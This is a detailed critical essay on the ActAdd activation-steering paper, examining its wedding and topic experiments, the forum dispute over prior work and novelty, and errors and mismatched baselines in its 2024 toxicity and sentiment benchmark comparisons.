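Steering should add very little computing time. The wedding vector alters a single position, so adding it takes 1,600 multiplications and 1,600 additions for each prompt. Processing one token with GPT-2-XL takes more than a billion of each.

In the paper's original abstract, Turner and colleagues write that ActAdd "scales naturally with model size". This is true of the computation required, because adding the vector takes work that grows only with the width of the residual stream, while processing a token takes work that grows roughly with the number of weights, which rises much faster. This doesn't establish whether steering works as well in large models.

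### Topics other than weddings

One test in the paper covers a wider range of subjects. Turner and colleagues made vectors from single words, each for a different topic, and had the model continue the opening "Did you know that". In v5, they generated 100 completions with each vector and 100 without steering, and asked GPT-3.5 for a yes-or-no judgment of whether each text was related to the topic. At a coefficient of 2, the share of relevant texts rose by 5 to 20 percent on every topic except art.

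With 100 completions, the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. Suppose that 5 percent of unsteered and 10 percent of steered completions are on topic. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{100}+\frac{0.10\times0.90}{100}}\approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 percentage points, which is not much less than the difference itself. For the ICLR revision, Turner and colleagues generated 1,000 completions per topic, which would reduce this error to about 1.2 points, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They report gains of 5 to 25 percent on all topics, with no exception for art. Since the judge, the sample size and the sampling rule all changed, it isn't clear which of them made the difference for art.

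The revised test is good evidence that topic steering works for more than one word. It also suggests that weddings were an unusually strong example, because a gain of 5 to 25 percent is much smaller than the jump from 2 to over 90 percent in the layer sweep. The tests use different prompts and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a reader who saw only the wedding results would expect too much of the method.

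Using a language model as the judge adds some uncertainty. For the May post, the group tried having text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, rate how far completions were about weddings. The ratings often seemed bad to the group, though fairly unbiased overall, so it counted words instead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini had the easier task of answering a yes-or-no question about topic, but a text can be on topic and still be repetitive or incoherent.

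### Stronger steering and generated text

The wedding vector's coefficient of 1 is low compared with the sample vectors' coefficients, most of which were from 3 to 15. Coefficients are not strictly comparable across vectors, because different contrast pairs give vectors of different lengths. In the May post's tests at layer 16, raising the wedding vector's coefficient to about 3 made wedding text steadily easier to predict, with little effect on other text, but beyond that the model's predictions began to deteriorate. At layer 6, the perplexity of unrelated text rose sharply with the coefficient. The group concluded that some of its demonstrations probably degraded the model's capabilities.

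In v5, Turner and colleagues write that they "thoroughly test" whether steered models keep their general capabilities. That description is generous, because the tests mostly use one topic, one small model and one low coefficient. The results support a narrower claim, that steering GPT-2-XL weakly towards weddings at a well-chosen layer leaves its other predictions almost unchanged.

Good predictions of existing text also don't guarantee good writing. In the perplexity tests, the preceding words come from the document, so a poor prediction has no effect on what follows. When the model generates text, each token becomes part of the context for the next, so an odd choice can lead to more odd choices. The appendix of v5 mentions one such problem, that words from the steering vector may appear too often in the completions, and suggests a higher repetition penalty. The group later measured the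 disfluency of generated text in its toxicity and sentiment benchmarks and found that steering increased it.

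## Criticism of the forum post and the changing claim to novelty

The tests in the May post compared the steered GPT-2-XL with the unsteered model, a one-word prompt and random vectors, but never with another research group's method. This omission became the main subject of dispute in the comments. The dispute began with a complaint about citations and grew into an argument over what was new in the post and how much scholarship a forum should expect of its contributors.

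### Task vectors and the missing comparison

The post had an enthusiastic reception. Thomas Kwa, one of the first commenters, called it "the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment" he had seen. In an edit dated 25 May, he said he now thought training from human feedback was more impressive in what it can get systems to do, but he still believed that editing activations had opened up more promising directions.

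The objections came mainly from a machine-learning researcher who posts as Dan H and whose comments appear on the forum's page *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*. He asked for a more thorough related-work section, which explains how a paper differs from earlier research. He had spent many minutes looking for a mention of one paper before finding a single sentence about it in a footnote.

That paper was *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, by Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, which had appeared in December 2022. They finetune a model on some task and subtract the original weights $\theta_0$ from the finetuned weights $\theta_1$. The difference is a task vector, and they add a multiple of it to the original model:

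$$\tau=\theta_1-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+\lambda\,\tau.$$

A negative $\lambda$ makes the model worse at the task. For example, one can make a model less toxic by finetuning a copy on toxic text and subtracting the resulting change in weights from the original model. Dan H pointed out that the paper compares this procedure with ordinary finetuning.

The formula resembles ActAdd's, with weights in place of activations, but a task vector takes far more work to compute. It has an entry for every weight in the model and requires finetuning, with a backward pass for every batch of training text, whereas a steering vector needs only two short forward passes. A commenter defending the post made this point and said that activation addition needs orders of magnitude less data and computation.

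Dan H accepted that ActAdd was more efficient but asked whether the efficiency came with worse performance. This seems to be the right question, because efficiency is of little use if the method barely works. If the main difference was that one group edited activations and the other weights, he wanted a deeper conceptual comparison or, preferably, many empirical ones. Another commenter, David Dalrymple, agreed that a peer reviewer could reasonably ask for a direct quantitative comparison, "at, say, reducing toxicity". Toxicity was a convenient choice because Ilharco and colleagues already had results on it. The first arXiv version of the ActAdd paper contains no such test, and the group's toxicity experiments did not appear until June 2024.

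Turner replied by moving the footnoted works into the post's appendix and adding a paragraph on task arithmetic. There he described the method as a "dual" version of activation addition, said it seemed interesting, and noted that it requires finetuning. In the comments he went further, calling the task-vector work exciting and naming an advantage he hadn't mentioned in the post: if nobody can train a model to be more honest directly, it may still be possible to train it to be less honest and subtract the result. He was also very unsure how much activation additions would achieve. He thought the results could range from "superficial stylistic edits" to switching a model's priorities on and off while it runs.

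### Is it one idea or several?

The most substantial criticism came from Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who posts as jsteinhardt. He at first assumed that the post was basically the same as the task-vector paper, and the added paragraph didn't help him. After Turner explained the difference, Steinhardt wrote a longer reply that relied less on that one paper. He argued that researchers had long modified activations in vision models, and that others had worked on controlling what language models write, swapping activations between runs, and pushing activations along directions found with a classifier. He saw all of this as variations on one idea and concluded that the group had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a new use.

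Part of his argument was that computing a direction by simple averaging is more or less the same as one step of gradient descent. For one kind of learned direction this is exactly right. Take a linear probe, a simple classifier that scores an activation vector $h$ by $w\cdot h$ and is meant to give positive scores to "Love" and negative ones to "Hate". Let $y$ be 1 for the activations $h_+$ and −1 for $h_-$, and let the loss be the usual logistic one,

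$$L(w)=\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot h_i}\big).$$

If training starts from $w=0$, the gradient is $-\tfrac12(h_+-h_-)$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w=\frac{\eta}{2}\,(h_+-h_-).$$

That is ActAdd's steering vector, up to a constant factor.

But the equivalence doesn't extend to all the earlier methods. Nishant Subramani and colleagues (2022) searched for a vector that would make a language model produce one particular sentence. Their loss depends on everything the model computes after the vector is added, so even one step of their search needs a backward pass through the network. Subtracting two prompts' activations can't replace that backward pass.

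Steinhardt also thought that an idea which works on activations usually works on weights. The two are closely related, since many layers add a bias, a fixed vector that is part of the weights, to their output. Adding a steering vector at every position is therefore the same as changing a bias. ActAdd, however, alters only the first few positions, which a bias can't do. A later post, *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, applies the idea of a contrast pair to weights. It finetunes a model on answers written under a positive instruction or under a negative one, and builds a vector for the trait from the resulting weights. This supports Steinhardt's expectation, though the method still needs the finetuning that ActAdd avoids.

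Other readers pointed to more related work. One recommended a paper on "concept algebra" in image generators, from the lab where he was a doctoral student. He noted that it gives conditions under which such edits should work, and guessed that the post's failed vectors might violate similar conditions. Another mentioned his own group's 2022 paper, which builds a "type vector" from words in a model's vocabulary to indicate what type of answer is expected. He didn't explain in his comment how the vector enters the model, so it isn't clear whether this was an earlier case of steering without optimization.

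The thread seems to have influenced the paper. Turner said that Steinhardt's reply would probably improve it. Steinhardt suspected that the post had missed one area, controlled text generation, and said he would be surprised if nobody there had tried modifying activations. The related-work section of v1 covers that area. In it, Turner and colleagues cite as "an early antecedent" the Plug-and-Play Language Model of Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues (2020), which uses a classifier to nudge a model's activations towards an attribute such as a positive tone. The task-vector paper also moved from a footnote to an entry in v1's table of prior work, but no experiment accompanied it.

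### A forum post or a journal submission

Much of the thread was about whether the criticism was fair. Oliver Habryka, a moderator of the forum, counted about ten works in the related-work section and thought that was plenty. He added that readers could link to anything missing in the comments. Daniel Filan then worked out that he and Dan H had such different impressions of the section because a formatting break made it appear to end early. Dan H admitted that he had thought it mentioned only two works. Turner later put the number at 14.

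Habryka also looked up a paper Dan H had co-written and found that its related-work section was mostly a list, with perhaps half a sentence on each entry. Dan H replied that the depth of a comparison should depend on how similar the works are. He said that comparisons with the two closest methods took up about half the text in another of his papers.

The complaint about the number of citations was mistaken, but the complaint about depth was sound. A reader who had never heard of task vectors could not have learned from one sentence in a footnote whether they did the same job better. Steinhardt made a similar point and worried that only one person had raised it. He thought a moderator was nitpicking at Dan H instead of answering him, and that responses like this had led other experts to give up on commenting. Turner disagreed because Habryka's correction had cleared up a real misreading. He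 added that he had written the section with Steinhardt's earlier criticism of the forum in mind. Steinhardt had said then that he skipped most posts about AI because he couldn't tell whether their authors knew the existing work or were reinventing it.

Raymond Arnold suggested thinking of a forum post as a journal submission rather than a finished article, which would make a comment about missing literature part of peer review. He conceded that the forum had no good way of marking which posts were finished. Another commenter thought it "kind of silly" to hold posts to a journal's standard at all. Arnold's analogy supports the critics more than the post, though, because reviewers ask for missing comparisons and expect authors to supply them.

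Dan H raised the question again in April 2024, under a forum post about making chatbots refuse requests or stop refusing them. He passed on a complaint from his co-author Andy Zou that the post should cite their work. The request was accepted as reasonable, and a related-work section was added to the post. Dan H said that people may post research without a literature review as long as they don't expect others to cite it. *Why I'm less of a shill for related work sections* describes how its writer, who had also pressed for such sections, came to doubt that this was useful. It argues that researchers should still know the surrounding work, but that teaching them research skills or writing literature reviews for them would do more to bring that about.

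### From "not the first" to "we introduce"

The May post's summary of prior work is careful about novelty. The group says there that it is not the first to steer a language model by adding vectors to the residual stream, but that it is the first to do so without using "machine optimization", such as gradient descent, to find the vectors. Elsewhere in the post, the group describes a "new" way of interacting with language models, and Steinhardt thought this wording could mislead people. The group also says that it coined the phrase "activation engineering" for techniques that steer a model by modifying its activations.

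In v1, Turner and colleagues kept the phrase but described the practice as "pioneered by" Subramani and colleagues and by Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2023). Hernandez's group had learned how to represent facts in a model's activations and used this to edit the model's knowledge. The abstract of v1 says that past work learned steering vectors, while ActAdd computes them from pairs of prompts. The forum announcement, *ActAdd*, is about as modest. It calls the method "unusual" in needing neither gradient descent nor training data besides the contrast pair.

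In v5, the group writes that it introduces activation engineering. It did introduce the name, but as a claim about the practice, this contradicts v1 and can't be true, since the papers by Subramani's and Hernandez's groups predate both versions. The group can't have overlooked them, because Turner's May post had already cited two papers on steering language models with added vectors. The new title also replaces "Without Optimization", which described what was distinctive about the method, with the broad term "Activation Engineering".

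### How Inference-Time Intervention finds its vectors

The narrower claim, to be first without optimization, depends largely on how one classifies Inference-Time Intervention. Kenneth Li and colleagues developed this method to make a model's answers more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, each paired with true and false answers.

They first record the output of every attention head while the model reads these answers. (Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and can bring in different information.) For each head they train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and they keep the heads whose probes are most accurate. If $T$ and $F$ are the sets of true and false answers and $h_i$ is the head's output for answer $i$, the vector for a selected head is the difference between two averages:

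$$v=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}h_i-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}h_i.$$

They then add a multiple of this vector to the head's output each time the model predicts a token.

With one true and one false answer, the formula becomes $h_+-h_-$, the same subtraction as in ActAdd. Training determines which heads to alter, but the direction comes from averaging. In v1, Turner and colleagues stress that Inference-Time Intervention needs labelled data and "some prior optimization", and that its experiments cover only truthfulness, while ActAdd had been tried on several goals. On labels, the two methods differ only in degree, since a person who picks "Love" as the positive prompt and "Hate" as the negative has labelled two examples.

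The table of prior work sorts methods by how they obtain a vector and by whether they change weights or activations. In v1 and v3, the method of Li and colleagues has its own row, "Differences in truthy attention heads", and ActAdd is the only entry under "Differences between prompt pairs". In v5, the two methods share ActAdd's row, which is the better classification if the table is about where the vector comes from. Because ActAdd no longer has its own category, the group has to rely on dates to claim that it was first, though it can still claim that its version is simpler.

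| Date | Work | Source of the vector | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Plug-and-Play Language Model | Gradients from a classifier | Activations |
| 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Gradient descent for each target | Activations |
| December 2022 | Task vectors | Difference between weights before and after finetuning | Weights |
| 2023, before the May post | Hernandez and colleagues | A learned encoding of facts | Activations |
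| May 2023 | GPT-2-XL post | Difference between two prompts | Activations |
| June 2023 | Inference-Time Intervention | Difference between averages, at heads chosen with probes | Activations |
| August 2023 | v1 of the paper | Difference between two prompts | Activations |

Inference-Time Intervention came out a few weeks after the forum post but about two months before v1, so which group was first depends on whether a forum post counts. During the dispute, Dan H had said that people usually go by the date a full-length paper appears on arXiv, because otherwise researchers would rush out snippets to secure priority. By that rule, Li and colleagues were first. But the post already contained the method, the samples and the first perplexity tests, so it seems fairer to count it in a history of the idea. The wording in v1, that Li and colleagues "independently developed a similar method", is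 compatible with either view.

If the post counts, the May claim is probably correct when limited to language models and to vectors found without optimization. It would be wrong if it covered other kinds of models. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had been computing directions for image generators since at least 2016, including one that makes faces smile. The group had also steered a maze-solving network with activation differences in March. Any claim to be first also depends on how thorough the search for earlier cases was, and the "type vector" paper may be such a case. The statement in v1 that earlier groups learned their vectors and this one computes them is safer, because it describes a difference in method without claiming to be first.

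### Representation engineering

In October 2023, Andy Zou, Dan H and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, which covers both reading concepts from a model's internal state and changing them. The term overlaps with "activation engineering" but is deliberately broader. Dan H explained that representations include weights as well as activations, and that many of the best-performing methods, such as the paper's own LoRRA, modify the weights. LoRRA changes representations by finetuning the model, so it lacks ActAdd's main saving in compute, which comes from avoiding finetuning.

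v5 places representation engineering among the work that followed ActAdd. The order is right whether one starts from the May post or from v1, but it doesn't show that Zou and colleagues got the idea from ActAdd, and several groups were by then using contrasts between activations. v5 distinguishes the two papers by their models and tasks, noting that ActAdd steers LLaMA-3, OPT and the GPT models for toxicity and sentiment. These differences between experiments don't show which method steers better on the same model and task, which someone choosing between them would want to know.

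## The 2024 toxicity and sentiment benchmarks

In June 2024, a year after readers of the May post had asked for comparisons with other methods, the group added some to v4 of the paper, using two new benchmarks that v5 keeps. In one, a model has to continue passages from the web without becoming toxic. In the other, it has to turn a film review from negative to positive, or the reverse. Based on the results, Turner and colleagues claim in v5 to have reached the state of the art (SOTA), the best published result on a benchmark.

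The group ran only ActAdd and the unsteered models, and copied all the figures for rival methods from other papers. The claim therefore depends on whether those papers measured the same things in the same way, and for the most part they did not.

### What the benchmarks measure

For the toxicity test, the group drew 1,000 openings at random from RealToxicityPrompts and had OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion) continue them. It sent each continuation to the Perspective API, a Google service that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The reported toxicity is the average of these scores, so a value of .134 doesn't mean that 13.4 percent of the texts were toxic. The group repeated the draw five times to calculate statistical significance.

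In the sentiment test, the model receives an IMDb film review and should continue it with the opposite sentiment. The success rate is the share of continuations that SiEBERT, a finetuned sentiment classifier, classifies as having that sentiment. The group again used 1,000 reviews at a time and tested positive-to-negative and negative-to-positive changes separately.

Both tests use the same contrast pair, "Love" minus "Hate", which is a point in the method's favour because neither word relates specifically to films or profanity. The group presumably used a negative coefficient to turn positive reviews negative. It warns that its account of how it searched for layers and coefficients "does not have complete statistics".

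A model could get a perfect toxicity score by writing the same harmless sentence every time, so the group also reports two measures of quality, disfluency and relevance. Disfluency is scored by davinci-002, which rates the continuation given the opening. For relevance, a small language model computes one vector to summarise the meaning of the opening and another for the continuation, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. A value near 1 means the two texts are about much the same thing.

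Some loss on both measures comes with the task. A friendly continuation of a hateful opening is surprising, which raises perplexity, and it differs from the opening, which lowers relevance. Turner and colleagues call the loss "partially unavoidable" for this reason, but the same reason applies to every other method in the tables.

### The rival methods

The three named competing methods adjust next-token probabilities at the end of the forward pass, rather than activations in the middle of it.

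Kevin Yang and Dan Klein's *FUDGE* (2021) trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired property, then multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's estimate. The classifier can be much smaller than the model generating the text, but it needs labelled training data.

PREADD is the closest relative of ActAdd. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, run the model both with and without an extra prefix $r$ in front of the text and compare the resulting probabilities. If $P(x)$ is the ordinary probability of the next token $x$ and $P(x\mid r)$ its probability after the prefix, the new probability is

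$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\;\propto\;P(x)\left(\frac{P(x\mid r)}{P(x)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

To reduce toxicity, PREADD uses a prefix that describes the following text as offensive, and sets α to −1. Suppose that the prefix raises the probability of "idiot" from 0.02 to 0.08 and leaves "and" at 0.05. PREADD then gives "idiot" a weight of 0.02 × (0.02/0.08) = 0.005 and "and" an unchanged 0.05, before rescaling all the weights to add up to 1. For sentiment, it sets α to 2, which exaggerates the effect of a prefix written to elicit praise or blame.

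PREADD needs no training, and its strength is adjustable and can be negative. This makes it possible to weight a prompt, which ordinary prompting does not allow and which Turner and colleagues count among the advantages of steering. The PREADD-S variant always uses the same handwritten prefix, while PREADD-D uses whichever sentence in a bank of 1,000 toxic sentences is most similar to the opening.

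In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) train two short prefixes for a frozen GPT-2, one on 5,000 toxic comments and one on 5,000 harmless ones, and favour tokens to which the model gives a higher probability with the harmless prefix. Strong steering of this kind tends to produce words that fit the target attribute but don't form grammatical sentences. To prevent this, they replace each probability $P$ in the comparison with $-1/\ln P$, which preserves the order of the tokens but narrows the gaps between them. In one positive-sentiment example, the weight of "good" after "The painting" drops from 0.91 to 0.67, while that of "of" rises from 0.38 to 0.46.

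The group also used a plain prompting baseline from Pei and colleagues. For toxicity, it adds one sentence before the opening, stating that the text does not perpetuate negative stereotypes, is not threatening or sexually explicit, and contains no profanity.

### Toxicity

These are the results in v5. In two rows the table gives the model that produced the figure, with v5's label in brackets.

| Method | Model | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance | Origin of the figures |
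|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | OPT | .134 | 8.9 | .369 | Own runs |
| ActAdd | OPT | .112 | 13.8 | .329 | Own runs |
| Unsteered | LLaMA-3 | .114 | 6.3 | .391 | Own runs |
| ActAdd | LLaMA-3 | .108 | 6.7 | .365 | Own runs |
| Prompting | OPT | .200 | 54.3 | .294 | Copied |
| FUDGE | OPT (v5: GPT-2 medium) | .128 | 22.1 | .329 | Copied |
| PREADD-S | OPT | .134 | 51.7 | .290 | Copied |
| PREADD-D | OPT | .122 | 56.6 | .326 | Copied |
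| Air-Decoding | GPT-2 medium (v5: GPT-2 large) | .185 | 48.3 | – | Copied |

The four rows from the group's own runs can be compared with each other. Steering lowers toxicity by about 16 percent on OPT and 5 percent on LLaMA-3, and Turner and colleagues report that both drops are statistically significant. This is sound evidence that a vector made from two words makes a model somewhat less toxic. The effect on LLaMA-3 is small, however. Switching from OPT to the newer LLaMA-3 without steering lowers toxicity by .020, and adding steering lowers it by a further .006.

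The claim to the state of the art rests on a different comparison, between ActAdd on OPT at .112 and PREADD-D at .122, the lowest of the rivals. Turner and colleagues describe this as 8 percent lower toxicity than the second-best method. They test such gaps with a one-sample t-test. If $\bar x$ is the average of ActAdd's five results and $s$ their standard deviation, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar x-0.122}{s/\sqrt5}.$$

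The formula allows for variation in ActAdd's results but treats the rival's .122 as exact, although it also comes from a sample of 1,000 openings. The original paper, by Pei and colleagues, gives some idea of the noise because it compared each PREADD variant with FUDGE on the same openings. Both differences were .006, with p-values of 0.38 and 0.46, which implies a standard error of .007 or .008. A lead of .010 is not much larger than that.

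The mismatch between the two groups' baselines is a bigger problem than sampling noise. Pei and colleagues also tested an unsteered OPT model of the same size on 1,000 random openings from the same dataset, and it scored .152. In v5 it scores .134. That difference of .018 is nearly twice the lead behind the claimed record.

The most likely cause is the sampling rule. v5 kept the 30 percent limit on likely tokens and the repetition penalty, whereas Pei and colleagues sampled from all tokens for the unsteered OPT, without a penalty. Excluding unlikely tokens may well remove some abusive text. Google may also have updated the Perspective API between the two studies.

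It is fairer to compare each method with the unsteered model from the same paper:

| Method | Unsteered toxicity | With the method | Change in toxicity | Change in disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd on OPT | .134 | .112 | −16% | +55% |
| ActAdd on LLaMA-3 | .114 | .108 | −5% | +6% |
| PREADD-D on OPT | .152 | .122 | −20% | +13% |
| PREADD-S on OPT | .152 | .134 | −12% | +4% |
| FUDGE on OPT | .152 | .128 | −16% | Not comparable |
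| Prompting on OPT | .152 | .200 | +32% | +9% |

By this measure, PREADD-D reduces toxicity the most, and ActAdd is level with FUDGE. This ranking is also uncertain, since a 20 percent cut from .152 may be easier to achieve than one from .134, but it is enough to refute the claim that ActAdd is ahead. It also corrects a misleading impression from v5's table, where PREADD-S appears to do nothing because its .134 happens to equal the group's figure for unsteered OPT.

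### Errors in the copied rows

Some of the copied figures are in the wrong place or under the wrong label. PREADD-D's relevance is .326 in v5, but Pei and colleagues report .284. The .326 comes from the neighbouring column of their table, where it is PREADD-D's toxicity on another set of openings. The error makes the competing method look better. FUDGE's row is labelled GPT-2 medium and cites the original FUDGE paper, but all three numbers match those that Pei and colleagues got by running FUDGE on OPT. Yang and Klein, who had earlier developed FUDGE, wrote PREADD with Pei, so they presumably set FUDGE up competently.

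The Air-Decoding row has the most serious mismatch. Zhong and colleagues got the .185 toxicity with GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 large, which v5 names, had a toxicity of .216. More importantly, they used prompts that RealToxicityPrompts classes as "challenging" rather than random ones. They removed any with a toxicity score above 0.5 and generated 20 continuations for each of the remaining 203. They measured perplexity with a third scoring model, GPT-2 large.

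PREADD's results show how much the choice of openings matters. Pei and colleagues tested random openings and the 1,000 most toxic ones in the dataset. The unsteered OPT scores .152 on the random openings and .375 on the most toxic ones. A score of .185 on openings chosen to be difficult could be a better result than ActAdd's .112 on random ones, so the two scores shouldn't be ranked together.

v5 has no test on the most toxic openings, although that is where a user would most need a method to work. PREADD's variants swap places there: the fixed prefix reaches .299 and the tailored one .326. People also rated 400 continuations from PREADD-S and 400 from the unsteered model. They judged 44 percent of the former and 56 percent of the latter toxic, and the difference in fluency was not significant. The evidence for ActAdd in v5's benchmarks comes entirely from automatic scores.

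### Why prompting looks so clumsy

In the toxicity table, OPT's disfluency score rises from 8.9 without steering to 54.3 with a one-sentence prompt in front, as though the prompt had made its English much less fluent. PREADD's scores are similar. ActAdd, at 13.8, appears to change what OPT writes with by far the least loss of fluency.

The large disfluency gap in v5's table comes almost entirely from a difference in how disfluency was measured. Pei and colleagues scored OPT at 49.9 with no prompt or other intervention, and prompting raised that to 54.3, an increase of 9 percent.

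The scoring models differ. Pei and colleagues used an older davinci model, which OpenAI has since discontinued, instead of davinci-002. The sampling rule probably matters more, because a tighter limit on the choice of tokens lowers perplexity. In their tests, FUDGE could choose only from the 100 likeliest tokens for technical reasons, and its disfluency was 22.1, less than half that of the unsteered model. Pei and colleagues attribute this to the sampling and warn against comparing the figure with the others. The limit in v5 is often much tighter than 100 tokens.

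Turner and colleagues do mention both differences. They print the copied numbers in grey, and in the reproducibility statement after the conclusion they name the other scoring model and the other sampling settings. But they don't apply this to their reading of the results. The caption of the sentiment table puts the loss of fluency at 1.5 to 3 times for ActAdd and 7 times for PREADD. The 7 comes from dividing PREADD's disfluency, on the old scale, by the unsteered OPT's on the new one. With matching baselines the ratios are quite different:

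| Method | Positive to negative | Ratio | Negative to positive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd on OPT | 8.95 to 24.2 | 2.7 | 9.38 to 20.95 | 2.2 |
| ActAdd on LLaMA-3 | 5.8 to 8.6 | 1.5 | 6.09 to 15.2 | 2.5 |
| PREADD-S on OPT | 51.3 to 68.4 | 1.3 | 49.6 to 67.1 | 1.4 |

PREADD raises disfluency by about a third, while ActAdd more than doubles it in three cases out of four. These ratios alone don't justify reversing the verdict, because the tight sampling rule makes the unsteered text so predictable that any disturbance looks large in proportion. In absolute terms, the increases on OPT are closer, at 12 to 15 points for ActAdd and 17 to 18 for PREADD. A fair comparison would require rerunning the rival methods and scoring all the results the same way, which v5 doesn't do.

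Turner and colleagues suspect that the other groups' methods succeed at the expense of fluency and relevance, and PREADD's relevance in the sentiment test is low, at about .25. But the paper that reports this score gives unsteered OPT only about .30, well below the .42 or .43 that Turner's group measured for the same model. The steepest fall in relevance is ActAdd's, from .426 to .275 on LLaMA-3 when the vector turns negative reviews positive. ActAdd's sentiment record comes from that same run.

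### Sentiment

The success rates follow, again with the unsteered result from the same paper beside each one. v5 prints only the group's own unsteered results.

| Method | Positive to negative: unsteered | With the method | Negative to positive: unsteered | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd on OPT | .175 | .432 | .445 | .564 |
| ActAdd on LLaMA-3 | .138 | .268 | .417 | .669 |
| Prompting on OPT | .168 | .307 | .141 | .365 |
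| FUDGE on OPT | .168 | .532 | .141 | .551 |
| PREADD-S on OPT | .168 | .631 | .141 | .624 |

ActAdd changes the sentiment in the intended direction on both models and in both directions, by 12 to 26 percentage points. That much is clear from the group's own runs. Oddly, the model that responds better depends on the direction: OPT moves more towards negative reviews and LLaMA-3 more towards positive ones. (The appendix of v5 gives the gain in positive reviews on OPT as 21 points, but the table implies 12.)

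The record is for steering from negative to positive sentiment, where ActAdd scores .669 on LLaMA-3 and PREADD-S scores .624 on OPT. With about 1,000 reviews each, this difference is roughly two standard errors, so chance is a smaller concern than the difference in models. OPT dates from 2022 and LLaMA-3 from 2024, and the comparison doesn't include PREADD on LLaMA-3. On OPT, where both methods have results, PREADD-S leads by .624 to .564. The figures show that the best combination of method and model in the table includes ActAdd, but they don't show that ActAdd is the better method.

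The unsteered results make even this doubtful. Without steering, OPT changes sentiment from positive to negative at similar rates in both papers, .175 in v5 and .168 in the PREADD paper. From negative to positive, however, the rates are .445 in v5 and .141 in the PREADD paper. ActAdd therefore started about 30 percentage points ahead of PREADD in the negative-to-positive direction, where it holds the record.

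One can allow for the different starting points by asking what share of the initial failures each method turned into successes, on balance. If $q_0$ is the success rate without the method and $q_1$ the rate with it, this share is

$$\frac{q_1-q_0}{1-q_0}.$$

When steering from negative to positive sentiment, ActAdd scores 43 percent on LLaMA-3 and 21 percent on OPT, compared with 48 percent for FUDGE and 56 percent for PREADD-S.

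Turner and colleagues noticed the discrepancy. They write that steering OPT from negative to positive always worked better for them than the reverse, whichever settings they tried, including those of the PREADD paper. If so, the sampling rule can't fully explain the discrepancy. The classifiers may also contribute, since Pei and colleagues finetuned their own on IMDb reviews. They also tried SiEBERT, which was nearly as accurate on their validation reviews, at 94.5 percent against 96.1. But a short continuation that begins in the middle of a review is harder to classify than a whole review, so the two classifiers' results may differ more on continuations. Neither paper establishes the cause. If PREADD's unsteered figure is too low, its .624 may be too low as well, and using the same classifier for both papers might have put it above .669.

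Because of the mismatch, the prompting row in v5's table appears to show that asking for positive text makes it less common. OPT writes positive continuations 44.5 percent of the time without the prompt and 36.5 percent of the time when the text begins with an announcement of very positive sentiment. In the original paper, the same prompt raised the success rate from 14.1 to 36.5 percent.

This weakens a further argument in v5. Turner and colleagues suggest that activation additions may bring out abilities that prompts can't, and cite their "superior results over prompting" as evidence. Those results are these copied rows. The version of OPT in them was not trained to follow instructions, and Pei and colleagues included the negative prompt partly to show how badly such a model follows instructions about what not to write. A prompt that lists stereotypes, threats and profanity may even make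 the model more likely to produce them. LLaMA-3, the more capable of the two models, has no prompting row.

For steering from positive to negative sentiment, the group doesn't claim a record, but writes that only one method outperforms ActAdd, and that it does so with a large loss of fluency (68.4 against 24.2). That method is PREADD-S, and the fluency comparison again mixes the two scales. The count is also wrong. FUDGE, in the row directly above PREADD-S, succeeds 53.2 percent of the time, against 43.2 percent for ActAdd on OPT, and its disfluency of 25.1 is practically the same. ActAdd does have higher relevance, .387 to .311. Perhaps the mistaken GPT-2 label in the toxicity table led the group to leave FUDGE out of a comparison meant to cover one model, but the printed wording is "the only method". With the LLaMA-3 model, ActAdd's .268 is below even the prompted OPT's .307.

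### Which methods a record has to beat

Turner and colleagues word their state-of-the-art claim differently across v5. In the abstract, they limit the sentiment claim to shifts from negative to positive. They list "SOTA on toxicity reduction and sentiment control" among their contributions without specifying a direction, and their conclusion is similarly broad. In the section that reports the sentiment results, they call the method "competitive".

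The group leaves out finetuning because it wants to compare only lightweight methods. This is reasonable for a practical comparison, but it means the claim to the best published result applies only to those methods, and the abstract doesn't mention this limit. The comparison also doesn't answer the May thread's question of whether task vectors, which need finetuning, reduce toxicity better than activation additions do.

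Among the lighter methods, the group considered but left out one by Yuxuan Gu and colleagues, who had reported a toxicity of .043, far below anything in the table. The group says it could not reproduce the result, which is a good reason to doubt the number, though readers would be better served by seeing it with a note. The other reason it gives is that the method's disfluency, 54.6, is "too high for practical use". By that standard the group should also have left out PREADD-D, which the table lists at 56.6 and which is the method ActAdd has to beat for the record.

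v5 also omits the better of two results from the Air-Decoding paper. On the same difficult openings, Zhong and colleagues found a toxicity of .185 for their own method, which v5 includes, and .148 for another method, DisCup. However, DisCup ran on the larger GPT-2 and wrote less fluently.

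## Conference reviews and the repeated comparison

The paper went through review at both ICML and ICLR, where reviewers look for the kind of mismatches found in v5's benchmark tables. The ICML review that the group acknowledges in v4 is not known to be public. ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers on OpenReview, together with the authors' replies. Three to five people usually review each ICLR submission. They describe its strengths and weaknesses, ask questions, score its soundness, presentation and contribution, and give an overall rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. The authors can then reply and revise the text before the decision.

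The scores, objections, replies and decision for the ActAdd submission could not be read, so this section is based on changes to the paper, which don't show who asked for them.

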